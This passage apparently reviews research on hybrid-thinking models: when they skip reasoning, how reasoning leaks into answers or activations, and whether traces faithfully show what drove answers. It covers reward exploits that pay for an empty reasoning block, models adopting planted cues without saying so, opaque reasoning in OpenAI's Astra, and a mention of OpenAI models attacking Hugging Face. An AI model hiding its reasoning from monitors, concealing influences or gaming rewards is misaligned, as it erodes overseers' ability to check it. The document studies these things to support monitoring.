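To score how well a model chooses its mode, the LHRM developers sampled several responses to each MATH-500 question in both modes and treated the mode with the higher average score as the right one. In a near tie, they took the mode with the shorter response. They call the share of questions on which the model picks the right mode hybrid accuracy. Two of their 7B models each got 93.8% of the answers right, but one picked the right mode 37.1% of the time and the other 71.9%.

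This is strong evidence that models with similar answer accuracy can differ greatly in how well they choose whether to think. It is weaker evidence about whether they skip thinking when they need it. Because so many answers were correct, near ties were probably common, and the rule for ties favours the shorter response. Much of the improvement may therefore be a fall in needless thinking, and a model that always skipped might also have scored well.

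VideoAuto-R1's published figures have the opposite gap. On MVBench, a test of video perception, and on MMVU, the confidence rule triggered reasoning for every question on which the first answer was wrong and the second was right. Missed thinking was zero by this measure, but it would also be zero for a rule that always triggered reasoning. On MVBench, the confidence rule triggered reasoning for 25% of questions and accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, so most of that reasoning was probably needless.

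### What to report beside the ratio

Calculating the ratio separately for each level of difficulty shows whether difficulty affects how often a model reasons. Before reinforcement learning, the 7B LHRM reasoned at a similarly high rate on every level of MATH-500. Afterwards, it reasoned less often on the easier levels. *Omni-AutoThink* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case with questions about audio. After ordinary GRPO, the model never reasoned on easy or hard questions, and its accuracy was 98% on the easy ones and 45% on the hard ones.

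Yang, Liu and colleagues also found that the model was more accurate when they trained it without reasoning, so reasoning might not have helped it on the hard questions. Zhang and colleagues object to fixed difficulty levels for this reason.

The right skip ratio also depends on the mix of questions. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared thinking and non-thinking modes in text-only models that judge other models' answers. On ordinary chat, the judge was right in both modes on 93.43% of items. On reasoning items, it was right only with thinking on 16.58% and only without thinking on 1.72%. A skip ratio of 90% could be harmless on the chat items. On the reasoning items, at least 6.58% would lose a trace the judge needed to answer correctly, even if the model chose perfectly when to think.

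Reports should also give accuracy separately for the inputs a model skipped and those it reasoned about. Xu and colleagues did this for their text-only model, which skipped reasoning on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 questions and on a smaller share of two harder competition tests. It was consistently more accurate on the questions it skipped, which they take as evidence that it chose the more suitable mode. But we would expect the same result from any model that skips the easier questions, even if reasoning traces would have made it more accurate on them. If a model gets 95% of its skipped questions right, its choice looks good if it would also get 95% with traces, but poor if it would get 99%. Checking the choice therefore requires running each group again in the other mode.

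Skip ratios also need to be reported for unfamiliar inputs. For TON's tests on new phone apps and Super-CLEVR, Wang and colleagues report accuracy but no skip ratio. On Google's apps, the 7B model chose the right type of action less often than the always-reasoning model. It may have skipped reasoning it needed, or it may have been worse at those apps whether or not it reasoned. Ratios can change considerably outside the training data. As the LHRMs trained on mathematics and general questions, their thinking ratio on programming tasks gradually rose, and their performance on those tasks improved.

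## Does an empty reasoning block mean that no reasoning took place?

A model can leave its reasoning block empty in at least three situations, and a program that only counts empty blocks doesn't distinguish between them. The model may have written its reasoning in the answer instead. It may have worked through intermediate steps in its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, without writing them down. Or it may have needed no such steps because it could go almost directly from the image and question to the answer. A single response can combine these, for instance when the model works out part of a problem in its activations and writes the rest in its answer.

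Wang and colleagues suggest that TON internalizes its reasoning, which would mean that it still reasons in steps it doesn't write out. This is right only if the reasoning is missing from the answer text and present in some form in the activations. They don't report checking the activations, and the closest experiments by others use text-only models in which the user, rather than the model, turns thinking off.

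### Reasoning that moves into the answer

Keye-VL, for example, selected its non-thinking mode for a right triangle problem and then did the whole calculation in its answer. *Beyond Correctness* tests for such cases with PatternEval, a set of 2,415 image prompts. A judging model, Seed-2.0-Pro, checked the visible part of each response for four faults: leaked reasoning (such as draft analysis, self-correction or thinking markers), needless repetition, unresolved contradictions, and performative reasoning (a show of analysis that doesn't support the conclusion). All 25 model configurations had more failures with thinking off than on. The gap was over 20 points in 17 of them, and the largest was 48.64 points.

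These gaps overstate how often models move their reasoning into the answer. A response counts as a failure if it has any of the four faults, so one that repeats its conclusion counts as much as one with a page of working. The researchers also chose prompts that tend to provoke failures and paid particular attention to difficult responses in non-thinking mode, so the gaps would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts. The judge also ignores any separate reasoning block, so a model that writes "wait, let me recount" fails only if those words appear in its answer. The gaps therefore partly reflect where the text appears rather than how much reasoning the model wrote.

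The leakage label also misses some reasoning. It excludes concise, polished explanations, so a neat three-line derivation doesn't count, even if it served the same function as a reasoning trace.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made the failures more common. *Beyond Correctness* offers an alternative, PatternRL, which also lowers the reward for each fault that a specially trained reward model detects. With PatternRL, the failure rate in non-thinking mode was 13.08 points lower for Qwen3-VL-4B and 14.35 points lower for Qwen3-VL-8B than with the correctness-only reward. Overall accuracy changed by less than a point. If the models had needed the leaked text to answer correctly, removing it should have reduced accuracy more. Either much of the text was unnecessary, or the models kept the useful steps in a polished form that the penalty allows.

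*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* gives an example of leaked reasoning in a text-only model, Qwen3-8B. The model had to find a length in a triangle inscribed in a circle, a problem from the competition set AIME24. With thinking off, it left its reasoning block empty but wrote out numbered steps in the answer, interrupted itself to say that something was wrong, and answered 51. With thinking on, it correctly answered 113.

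The paper also counts reflection words such as "wait" and "hmm" across all responses to a test. In non-thinking mode, Qwen3-8B wrote 646 on MATH-500 and 184 on AIME24, according to the results table. (The running text attaches the 646 to AIME24, apparently by mistake.) With thinking on, it wrote 83,703 and 12,184. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, wrote none on either test.

Such words are a poor way to detect reasoning, because a model can reason without them. In a further check, another language model judged that 92 to 100% of the non-thinking responses from three Qwen3 models contained reasoning. Qwen3-8B's responses to AIME24 contained only 24 reflection words in that check, but the judge found reasoning in 98% of the responses.

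Training on reasoning traces seems to cause at least some of this. The researchers fine-tuned the same base model on different data, and the version that saw only direct answers averaged 430 tokens on MATH-500, wrote no reflection words and got 53.1% right. A hybrid version, which also saw traces, averaged 2,971 tokens in non-thinking mode, wrote 64,622 reflection words in total and got 77.4% right. Reasoning had carried over into the non-thinking mode, along with much of its benefit. The carry-over isn't uniform, though, because on AIME24 the hybrid version's non-thinking answers were short and contained only one reflection word.

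Developers can reduce the amount of reasoning that appears in non-thinking responses. The paper's recipe uses a larger number of direct answers, takes them from different questions than the reasoning traces, and teaches the model to reason before teaching it to switch between modes. On MATH-500, non-thinking responses fell from 1,085 tokens to 585, and reflection words fell from 5,917 to 522, with no loss of accuracy in either mode.

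### When the reward pays for the label

Rewarding a model for skipping the reasoning block can encourage it to reason in its answer instead. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines text-only methods that give a correct answer a higher reward in non-thinking mode than in thinking mode, and that identify the mode by the response's first token. If the two rewards are 2 points and 1 point, a response that opens with the non-thinking token and then reasons at length in its answer earns 2 points if correct, and it is more likely to be correct than a genuinely direct answer. GRPO will therefore reinforce it over both a direct answer and a response that reasons in thinking mode.

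After the first stage of training with AutoThink, one of these methods, responses to AIME24 classed as non-thinking averaged 10,845 tokens, and those classed as thinking averaged 11,976. A skip ratio based on the first token would count the non-thinking responses as skips, although they were only about 9% shorter on average.

TON gives no extra reward for an empty block, so it doesn't create this incentive. AdaThinking-E and EVAThink both favour direct answers under some conditions and classify the mode by how the response begins. They may be open to the same exploit, but it would be easy to spot because the direct answers would become long.

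### Asking for the answer alone

Users can also try to stop the reasoning with an instruction. Lei, Lin and colleagues tested this on six text models in *Thinking Inertia* (2026). They removed the final answer from each model's visible text and had GPT-5.5 judge whether the remaining text contained at least one reasoning step towards the answer. A single line of arithmetic counts as a step, but a lead-in such as "the answer is" doesn't. Five human annotators agreed with the judge 98.8% of the time on average.

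With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still included a visible reasoning step in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Across the models, visible reasoning was rarest on yes/no questions, more common on multiple-choice questions and most common on open-ended ones. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because models more readily gave only an answer when the researchers rewrote the same questions to include candidate answers.

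A strict instruction to output only the answer had limited success. On open-ended tasks, the share of responses that complied rose from almost zero to about 40% across five models, while mean accuracy fell by about 15 points. This drop suggests the visible steps had been contributing to the answers, although an unusual instruction may also disrupt a model in other ways.

The drop was much larger than PatternRL's, but the two results are compatible, because the strict instruction ruled out even the short explanation that PatternRL allowed. Lei and colleagues also only told the models to answer in the new style, while PatternRL trained them to do it.

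### A direction from non-thinking to thinking

Anyone can read a model's answer text, but to find out whether the model has drawn on its thinking mode internally, researchers have to examine its activations. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, did this with three text-only hybrid models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B. Such models often become much more accurate when developers train them further in non-thinking mode. They asked how much of that gain depends on reasoning behaviour that the original model already had in thinking mode. They trained the models with GRPO, with supervised fine-tuning and with self-distillation, in which a model serves as its own teacher, and tested them on 120 competition mathematics problems.

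At every layer, a model holds a vector for each token, and later layers read this vector and add to it. Liu and Honavar averaged the vectors at layer 20 over the tokens that the original model generated in each mode, then took the difference:

v = h_think − h_no-think

The vector v runs from the original model's average non-thinking state to its average thinking state. For each trained version, the drift d is how far its average non-thinking state has moved along v, as a fraction of v's length. The original model has a d of 0 with thinking off and 1 with thinking on.

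The versions with the highest accuracy had generally shifted furthest towards thinking. In Qwen3-8B, 500 steps of GRPO moved the average non-thinking state by a distance equal to 66% of the original gap, and the average thinking state by 10%. The two modes became more alike mostly because the non-thinking mode changed.

The drift might still have been a side effect of better answers. Liu and Honavar therefore tested its influence directly, first by steering the original model. They left its weights alone, but while it generated text in non-thinking mode they shifted the vector of every new token:

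h_t ← h_t + α · v

They tried five values of α between 0.5 and 2. At the best value, the untrained model's accuracy gain was 92% to 110% of the gain achieved by the best trained version of the same model. This closed about 70% of the gap to its accuracy in thinking mode.

They then reversed the shift in the trained models, removing exactly the drift that each had acquired:

h_t ← h_t − d · v

If the gain in accuracy had nothing to do with the drift, it should survive this. The leakage ratio measures how much of it disappears:

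λ = (A_trained − A_reversed) / (A_trained − A_original)

A_original is the original model's accuracy in non-thinking mode, A_trained is its accuracy after training, and A_reversed is the trained model's accuracy after the drift is reversed. If training raises accuracy from 25% to 45% and reversing the drift lowers it to 34%, the model has lost 11 of the 20 points it gained, so λ is 55%.

Nine trained versions had both become more accurate and drifted towards thinking. Their leakage ratios ranged from 42% to 79%, with the highest in a self-distilled version of Qwen3-8B. The ratios were around 50% for GRPO and 60% for supervised fine-tuning.

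The loss also grew steadily with the drift. In Qwen3-8B, a drift of half the gap accounted for a loss of about 8 points of accuracy, whichever method had produced the drift. Steering the original model forward by the same distance raised its accuracy by a similar amount. The two estimates differed by 2.6 points on average, so the result is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of the trained models.

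General damage from interfering with the models' activations is a poor explanation for the loss of accuracy. Shifting the activations along a random direction left accuracy essentially unchanged. Two other trained versions had drifted away from thinking and become less accurate. For them, d is negative, so the same formula pushes the model towards thinking, and applying it raised their accuracy. Reversing the drift did make the models repeat themselves more often, but most of the loss remained when counting only responses that ended normally.

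### Leakage is mostly visible

The responses suggest that when the reasoning block is empty, a good part of the reasoning appears in the visible answer rather than happening silently. At its best setting, steering raised the density of reflection words and similar markers to between 89% and 97% of the level in thinking mode. Reversing the drift removed, on average, 64% of the markers that training had added. The direction v seems to control, to a large extent, whether the model reasons in its answer, and the activations reveal where this behaviour originates.

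The leakage ratio may understate the leakage, because a single direction at one layer needn't capture all of it. The remaining 21 to 58% of the gain may include more, and Liu and Honavar warn against treating that remainder as a new ability to answer directly. Competition mathematics also gives a model a lot to reason about, which leaves more room for this kind of leakage than a question about how many spheres are in a picture. Neither the three models nor the tests involved images.

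Another problem with v is that its two averages come from different texts, since a model writes different words in thinking mode. The vector could partly represent those words rather than the mode. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) avoids this by holding the text fixed. Zhu, Liu and colleagues ran the same response through the original model twice, once after the opening of a thinking block and once after an empty block. They used the differences to build a set of eight directions that separate the modes.

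Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO in non-thinking mode. On 90 AIME problems, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its responses grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the average number of reflection words rose from 1.3 to 13. When they replaced the trained model's values along the eight directions with the original model's, 75% of the gain in accuracy disappeared. When they put the trained model's values into the original model instead, it achieved a considerable part of the gain.

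This is well above the roughly 50% that Liu and Honavar found for GRPO. The results are compatible, since eight directions can carry more of the difference between the modes than one, and the studies also differed in their training and in their test problems. Together they are strong evidence that, at least on mathematics, reinforcement learning in non-thinking mode largely teaches these models to use their thinking mode without its tags.

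Zhu and colleagues exaggerated the effect of GRPO training by multiplying the change it had made to the 8B model's weights by up to three. At three times the change, 51% of responses contained a closing think tag, even though the prompt had already closed the reasoning block. The original model never wrote that tag in 1,260 non-thinking responses. Across all the exaggerated versions, the tag typically came 91% of the way through a response, almost exactly where it comes in thinking mode. These models were writing a reasoning trace in the answer and then closing it. Accuracy reached 72%, just short of the original model's 74% with thinking on.

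GRPO has this effect even without a bonus for skipping. Among responses to the same question, those with higher advantages tended to resemble thinking more closely, so each update moved the model in that direction. Zhu and colleagues also found that a small set of attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, detect the empty block and keep the model in non-thinking mode. Training had its effect through those same heads. The empty block is therefore an input that influences what the model writes next, and training can weaken that influence.

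### How much a model can do with nothing written

None of this measures how well a model can do when it writes only the answer. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks of mathematics, programming, knowledge and other skills. They used prompts and output format restrictions to keep the models from writing reasoning before the answer. For each model, they estimated how long a person takes on tasks that the model completes correctly half the time.

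For GPT-5.5, that horizon is about three minutes. The horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, it will reach about 25 minutes by 2030. The estimate stops at GPT-5.5, so it probably understates what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

A second measure replaces human time with the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve the question in eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens, which means that without writing any reasoning, it gets about half of the questions right at the difficulty where o3-mini needed about that many tokens.

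The three minutes describe the task, not what happens inside the model. A model might work through the steps a person would take, or it might recognise the type of problem and retrieve most of the answer. Ward and colleagues included some questions that test only factual recall, and for some benchmarks they used another model's estimates of human solving times. They also note that forcing short answers may disadvantage reasoning models, and that their tests measure what a model could do invisibly, which may be more than it usually does.

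OpenAI has studied what increases this ability. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report that models reason better without a trace when the base model has a lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately, and that some changes to a model's architecture also help. They regard the ability to reason without a trace as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. The LessWrong user draganover, in the post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all leading developers to publish theirs.

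This matters for anyone who wants to keep reasoning visible, because the first stage of training aims to improve text prediction. A developer can avoid a particular architecture, but is unlikely to choose to train a base model that predicts text badly.

### Recurrent depth in OpenAI's Astra

One architectural change, recurrent depth, has already caused a dispute. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes each token through some of its layers several times before writing the next token. If a model has 40 layers and runs ten of them four times, each token goes through 70 layer steps, and every loop can build on the result of the previous one. Looping therefore raises the depth limit that *Ceiling of a Task* describes for a model that writes no reasoning trace, without adding any text.

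The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported that OpenAI had used the technique in Astra, a model it was about to release. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, writes that the technique is used in part of the model's architecture to save computing power. As a result, some of the model's reasoning steps never appear in natural language.

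Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the report had caused undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki still expected monitoring through traces to become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on such changes in architecture. He said strengthening this monitoring was a core goal of OpenAI's research and promised more details about Astra's design.

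The critics raised different objections. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's statement that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the step potentially reckless, noting that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Several other experts told Kahn that Astra's own reasoning wasn't necessarily harder to follow, but they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. OpenAI's assurance that it had limited the looping in Astra addresses Adler's objection better than theirs.

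Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, writes that safety researchers believe Astra reasons less in visible text, and that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does include a chapter on monitorability, with tests under ordinary and adversarial conditions.

The role of perplexity in OpenAI's November study supports Pachocki's view that monitoring would become harder even without a new architecture. But the study also found that some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without writing out a trace, as the critics had feared. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, likewise reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

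An outsider who sees an empty reasoning block needs to know how long a chain of unwritten steps the model could have run. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this into a measure, based on an earlier definition from Google DeepMind. The measure is meant to help companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. It gives an upper limit, so a model with a high limit may still answer a simple question about a picture very directly.

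### Has TON internalized its reasoning?

On CLEVR, TON's reasoning can't have moved into the answer, because its responses averaged 28 tokens, including tags, which is too few to list eight objects. The correct answer to the geometry problem with the circle also showed no working. For GeoQA as a whole, the published average lengths combine responses with and without traces, so some answers may still contain working. Measuring only the responses without traces would settle this.

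The leakage studies don't apply directly to TON either. They examine models that had a fully developed thinking mode before the training being studied. TON starts from Qwen2.5-VL, which had no such mode for later training to reactivate, although it could already reason step by step when prompted.

The remaining possibilities are that the model takes silent steps or takes none. For counting, the most relevant evidence comes from Che and colleagues, who found that a model from the same family built up a count in its layers even though it had never learned to skip reasoning. If TON counts three solids in the same way, it is using an ability the original model already had. Training may have made that ability more reliable and taught the model when to rely on it, but it wouldn't have turned a written procedure into a silent one.

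Geometry would be a better test because the written solution has an intermediate result to look for. In the circle problem, the radius to B meets the tangent at a right angle, so the angle at the centre O is 90 − 36 = 54 degrees, and the angle at C is half of that, 27 degrees. If the model has internalized this reasoning, its activations should represent 54 before it writes 27.

Researchers could look for the intermediate step with the method Che and colleagues used for dots. They would give the model a second version of the problem in which the angle at A is 40 degrees, so the angle at O is 50 and the answer is 25. They would then replace selected internal states with the corresponding ones from the first version. If states that carry the 54, but not the original 36, change the answer from 25 to 27, the model is using the intermediate step. If the researchers find no such states, the model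 may be using a shortcut or a remembered answer, or they might have looked in the wrong place. The problems would have to be new, because TON's geometry test may have overlapped with its training data.

A positive result would support Wang and colleagues' claim only if the silent step were weak or missing in direct answers at the start of reinforcement learning and grew stronger as the skip ratio rose. If the step is just as strong at the start, the model could already do the reasoning silently and learned to stop writing it out. Practice at answering directly could also raise accuracy by teaching the model a shortcut that doesn't use the 54. All three kinds of learning would produce the same curves of rising reward and falling length that Wang and colleagues published.

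## When a trace does appear, does it show how the answer was reached?

TON's example traces for geometry began as explanations of an answer the model already had. Wang and colleagues say the same of the traces for counting. Such explanations don't record how anyone found the answer, but they can still be sound derivations. After fine-tuning, the model writes its trace before its answer, so the answer can draw on every step. The origin of the training traces therefore doesn't show whether the trained model's traces reflect what produced its answers.

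### What TON's published traces show

In the counting trace that ends in 8, the model describes its input as a set of entries giving each object's size, colour, material, shape, rotation and coordinates, but the input was a picture. The model then rules out duplicates because the entries differ in these values. It quotes no rotation or coordinates and had none to compare, so the check can't have happened as described.

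TON isn't the only model that does this. In its trace for a Super-CLEVR picture, the comparison model that always reasons looked for a matte car, wrote that the car wasn't listed, and added that every material in the "given data" was metal or rubber. Wang and colleagues describe no fine-tuning on counting traces for that model, so either they left out a step or the wording came from somewhere else. Their code repository has fine-tuning data for the phone and geometry tasks but none for counting, which makes the source of the wording hard to check.

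Even so, the model named eight objects and answered 8, and it may well have needed the list to keep count. One could test this by deleting an object from the list, letting the model continue, and seeing whether it answers 7. Wang and colleagues report no such test.

The geometry traces give better evidence that the answer depends on the trace, because one of them contains a mistake. In the problem about the sloping road, the always-reasoning model inverted a ratio, got a horizontal distance of 4.5 instead of 8, and calculated √(36 + 20.25) = 7.5, which it gave as its answer. A model that had found its answer some other way would be unlikely to reach the same wrong number. TON's trace for this problem goes from 8 to √(36 + 64) = 10, and every number follows from the ones before it except a ratio of 3 to 4, which appears without explanation, although the problem gives a sine of 3/5.

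The always-reasoning model's trace about the three solids dates the green cylinder to 1919 and calls it both opaque and transparent, but these errors don't affect the count, and the answer, 3, is correct. In TON's counting trace, the false description of the input may likewise have had no effect on the answer, or the whole list may have had none. The researchers picked only a handful of examples, so these can't show how common either case is.

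Checking whether answers are right doesn't help much in judging whether a trace shows how the model reached them. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) checks whether each step that describes the image matches it, and finds that this is only weakly related to whether the final answer is right. Matching the image also isn't quite the same as faithfulness as defined earlier, since a trace is still faithful if the model misreads a picture, writes down the misreading and bases its answer on it.

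### Planting a cue

The usual test of faithfulness creates a cause that the researchers know about. They ask a question and record the answer. Then they ask it again with a cue that favours a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions it:

mention rate = P(trace mentions the cue | answer switched to the cued option)

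In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues (not the group behind R1-V) ran an influential version of this test on text-only models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), Chen's group found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on other measures of faithfulness but were often less likely to mention such cues.

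*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so a missing mention is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. The professor's remark might lead a model to write arguments for D, and those arguments might then produce the answer. Every step in the trace would have contributed to the answer, and the trace would leave out only why the model chose those steps. That is still a serious omission for an observer who wants to know whether the professor's remark influenced the answer.

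Most planted cues appear in the user's message, where a model can easily refer to them. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) also placed cues elsewhere, in a text-only test of 15 models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model can learn from either the user's message or a software tool's output whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue is either a plain summary of the user's politics or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer them.

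They set a stricter standard than a mention. The trace has to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. Two rates combine to give the share of all cued responses that follow the preference without stating this:

unstated adoption = P(answer follows preference) × [1 − P(decision stated | answer follows)]

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those have a trace that states the decision, unstated adoption is 20%.

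All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference than when they read it in a summary. The models adopted the preference without saying so 3 to 21 percentage points more often when it came from a tool output. The cue was worded identically in both places, so only its position and the surrounding tool call can explain the difference.

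Trouble understanding the raw material doesn't seem to explain the other gap. In a separate task, 11 of the models each identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time. When Gema and colleagues compared summaries and raw material that these models rated equally clear, the models still stated the decision 13 to 14 points more often for summaries.

Instructions to be more open had mixed effects. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tool and user cues in seven models, but in four of those this was mainly because the models more often adopted cues in the user's message without saying so. The absolute rates depend on the judging model, since a second judge found more stated decisions for every model tested, but the differences between conditions held with both judges.

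### Cues in the image and cues in the text

Like Gema and colleagues' raw material, a picture rarely states anything outright. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) directly compared text and image cues in vision-language models, using 100 questions about which of two boxed objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. The text cues were a written hint, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint printed on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' positions on the left or right.

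Each question came in two versions, with the cue favouring the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other. The researchers examined the traces for questions the model got right in the first version and wrong in the second. Ordinary models, and models trained only to imitate example traces, almost never gave the cue as a reason. Models trained with reinforcement learning, such as QVQ and Gemini 2.5, did so much more often, but less often for image cues than for text cues. They almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or an object's position.

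The advantage of reinforcement learning here doesn't match Yanda Chen and colleagues' results as described, though the models and cues differ. Balasubramanian and colleagues also had incomplete access to the commercial models' reasoning. They saw only a summary of o4-mini's trace and prompted Gemini to write its reasoning in its answer.

They suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it would seem reasonable. Results on two sets of photographs fit this idea. In the first, models judge whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the background can mislead them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 96% of the time when the background matched the bird and 64% when it didn't. Across 12 models, 41% to 94% of traces gave the surroundings as a reason. In the second set, models judge whether a celebrity's hair is blond, which is more often true of the women in the set. Eleven models never gave gender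 as a reason, and the twelfth did so 1% of the time.

This comparison also shows that models can readily report an influence that comes from the image. But the contrast between the two sets is less stark than it seems, because gender may have changed only a few answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on hair colour was 91% when gender pointed to the correct answer and 88% when it didn't. If so few answers changed, even a model that reported every influence on its answers would seldom have mentioned gender. The two groups also contain different photographs, so we can't tell which answers gender changed.

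The newest results show that a cue mentioned more often doesn't necessarily have less influence. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked four open models about the colour of a polygon and added marks to the image suggesting a wrong answer. A second condition added a text hint suggesting the same wrong answer. The table covers only scenes that each model got right without any cue. "Silent" means that the model followed the cue and mentioned neither the marks nor the hint.

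| Model | Scenes | Followed image cue | Of these, silent | Followed image and text cues | Of these, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 | 40 | 49 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 | 2 | 24 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 | 4 | 33 | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 | 7 | 16 | 11 |

With the text hint, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave more wrong answers. Its explanations also mentioned the cues far more often, but usually only the hint. Of the explanations for its 49 wrong answers, 35 mentioned only the hint and eight mentioned the marks in the image. An observer who counted any mention as a full account would miss the image cue in most cases.

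InternVL3.5-8B, by contrast, mentioned the marks in 27 of the 31 cases where it followed them, so models do sometimes mention image cues. They did so much less often on recoloured photographs, where the four models followed the marks 39 times in total and mentioned them once.

When a trace doesn't mention a mark, the model may have noticed the mark and left it out, or the mark may have influenced the answer without the model being able to identify it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't ask the models whether they could see the marks, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), which has models describe the differences between two images, finds that models sometimes fail to perceive a detail and sometimes give reasoning that is disconnected from what they perceived.

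On 40 polygon scenes, asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to list its evidence and acknowledge any cues eliminated the cases where it followed a cue without mentioning it, but it still followed the cues in 39 of the 40 scenes. On recoloured photographs, the same request raised the error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%.

A doubt in a trace can be just as misleading. In a text-only test, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) had models estimate a figure from several sources, one of which reported an impossible statistic. On customer retention, Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the statistic in 15.4% of its traces but still endorsed the source in about 65% of those traces. A reader who saw the doubt might wrongly assume the model had discounted the source.

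### Removing an object instead of adding a cue

Planted cues are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from ordinary visual evidence. *Counterfactual Tests* therefore removes something that was already in the picture, such as a backpack. Software edits the image, and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to each answer before and after the edit:

shift = ½ Σ |p_before(k) − p_after(k)|

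The sum runs over the answer options k. A shift of 0 means removing the object did not change the answer probabilities, and a shift of 1 means all the probability moved to different answers. Faithful explanations should mention the object more often when the shift is large, so the score is the correlation between the shift and whether the model mentions the object.

Researchers tested eight open vision-language models on about 5,300 pairs of images. The models' reasoning didn't reliably show which objects affected their answers. It sometimes left out an object whose removal changed the answer probabilities a great deal, and mentioned objects whose removal made little difference. Explanations written after the answer reflected these changes more closely than reasoning written before it.

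Explanations written after the answer aren't necessarily more honest. A model that reasons first may describe much of the scene, including objects that turn out not to matter, which lowers its score. A later justification can concentrate on the object that did matter. One of the eight models, R-4B, can choose whether to think, but the researchers switched off native thinking where they could and asked for a visible explanation instead. The results therefore don't directly measure the traces R-4B writes when it chooses to reason.

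### Had the model already settled on its answer?

A trace may mention all the right evidence and still come too late to affect the answer. To check, researchers can cut the trace off at several points, make the model answer immediately, and find the earliest point after which its answer stops changing. If the answer is already fixed after the first sentence, the rest of the trace can at most have confirmed it. Some early answers will match the final one by chance, since a model guessing among four options would match it about a quarter of the time.

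VideoAuto-R1's scores allow a crude version of this test, because the model answers once before its trace and once after. On VideoMMMU, the second answers were 4.1 points more accurate, so the answer must have changed on at least 4.1% of the questions. On VideoMME, the first and second answers were equally accurate, so the trace either rarely changed the answer or spoiled about as many answers as it corrected.

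A model's reading of the image may also become fixed early. Jin and colleagues found that remarks about rechecking the image became rarer as a trace went on, while remarks about the model's own reasoning peaked around the middle. Such remarks are only a rough guide, because a model can use the image without commenting on it.

Researchers can also replace the trace and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the model may still have copied the new trace's conclusion without using the steps that lead to it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues swapped in reasoning from the version without cues, and separately supplied only the answer that this reasoning led to. In some settings, the answer alone had a larger effect than the full reasoning.

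Sometimes a model's reasoning steps contradict its answer. In one of Balasubramanian and colleagues' examples, the model writes that a refrigerator looks smaller and farther away than a door, then concludes that the refrigerator is closer. They found such reversals more often when a cue favoured the wrong answer, so a reversal is a useful warning even if the model never mentions the cue. Reversals were less common with image cues, where a warning would be most useful.

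### Does choosing to think mean that the trace did the work?

With a model that can skip its reasoning, it is tempting to treat the presence of a trace as evidence that the model needed it. That depends on how well the model chooses. With q as the share of inputs that need a trace, m as the rate of missed thinking and f as the rate of needless thinking, the share of traces that the model needed is

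P(needed | trace) = q(1 − m) / [q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f]

In the earlier example, model A never skipped a trace it needed, and 80% of the traces it produced were needed. Model B chose when to think no better than a coin toss, and 40% of its traces were needed. That is the same as the share of all inputs that need a trace, so an observer can't tell from seeing model B think whether the input needed one.

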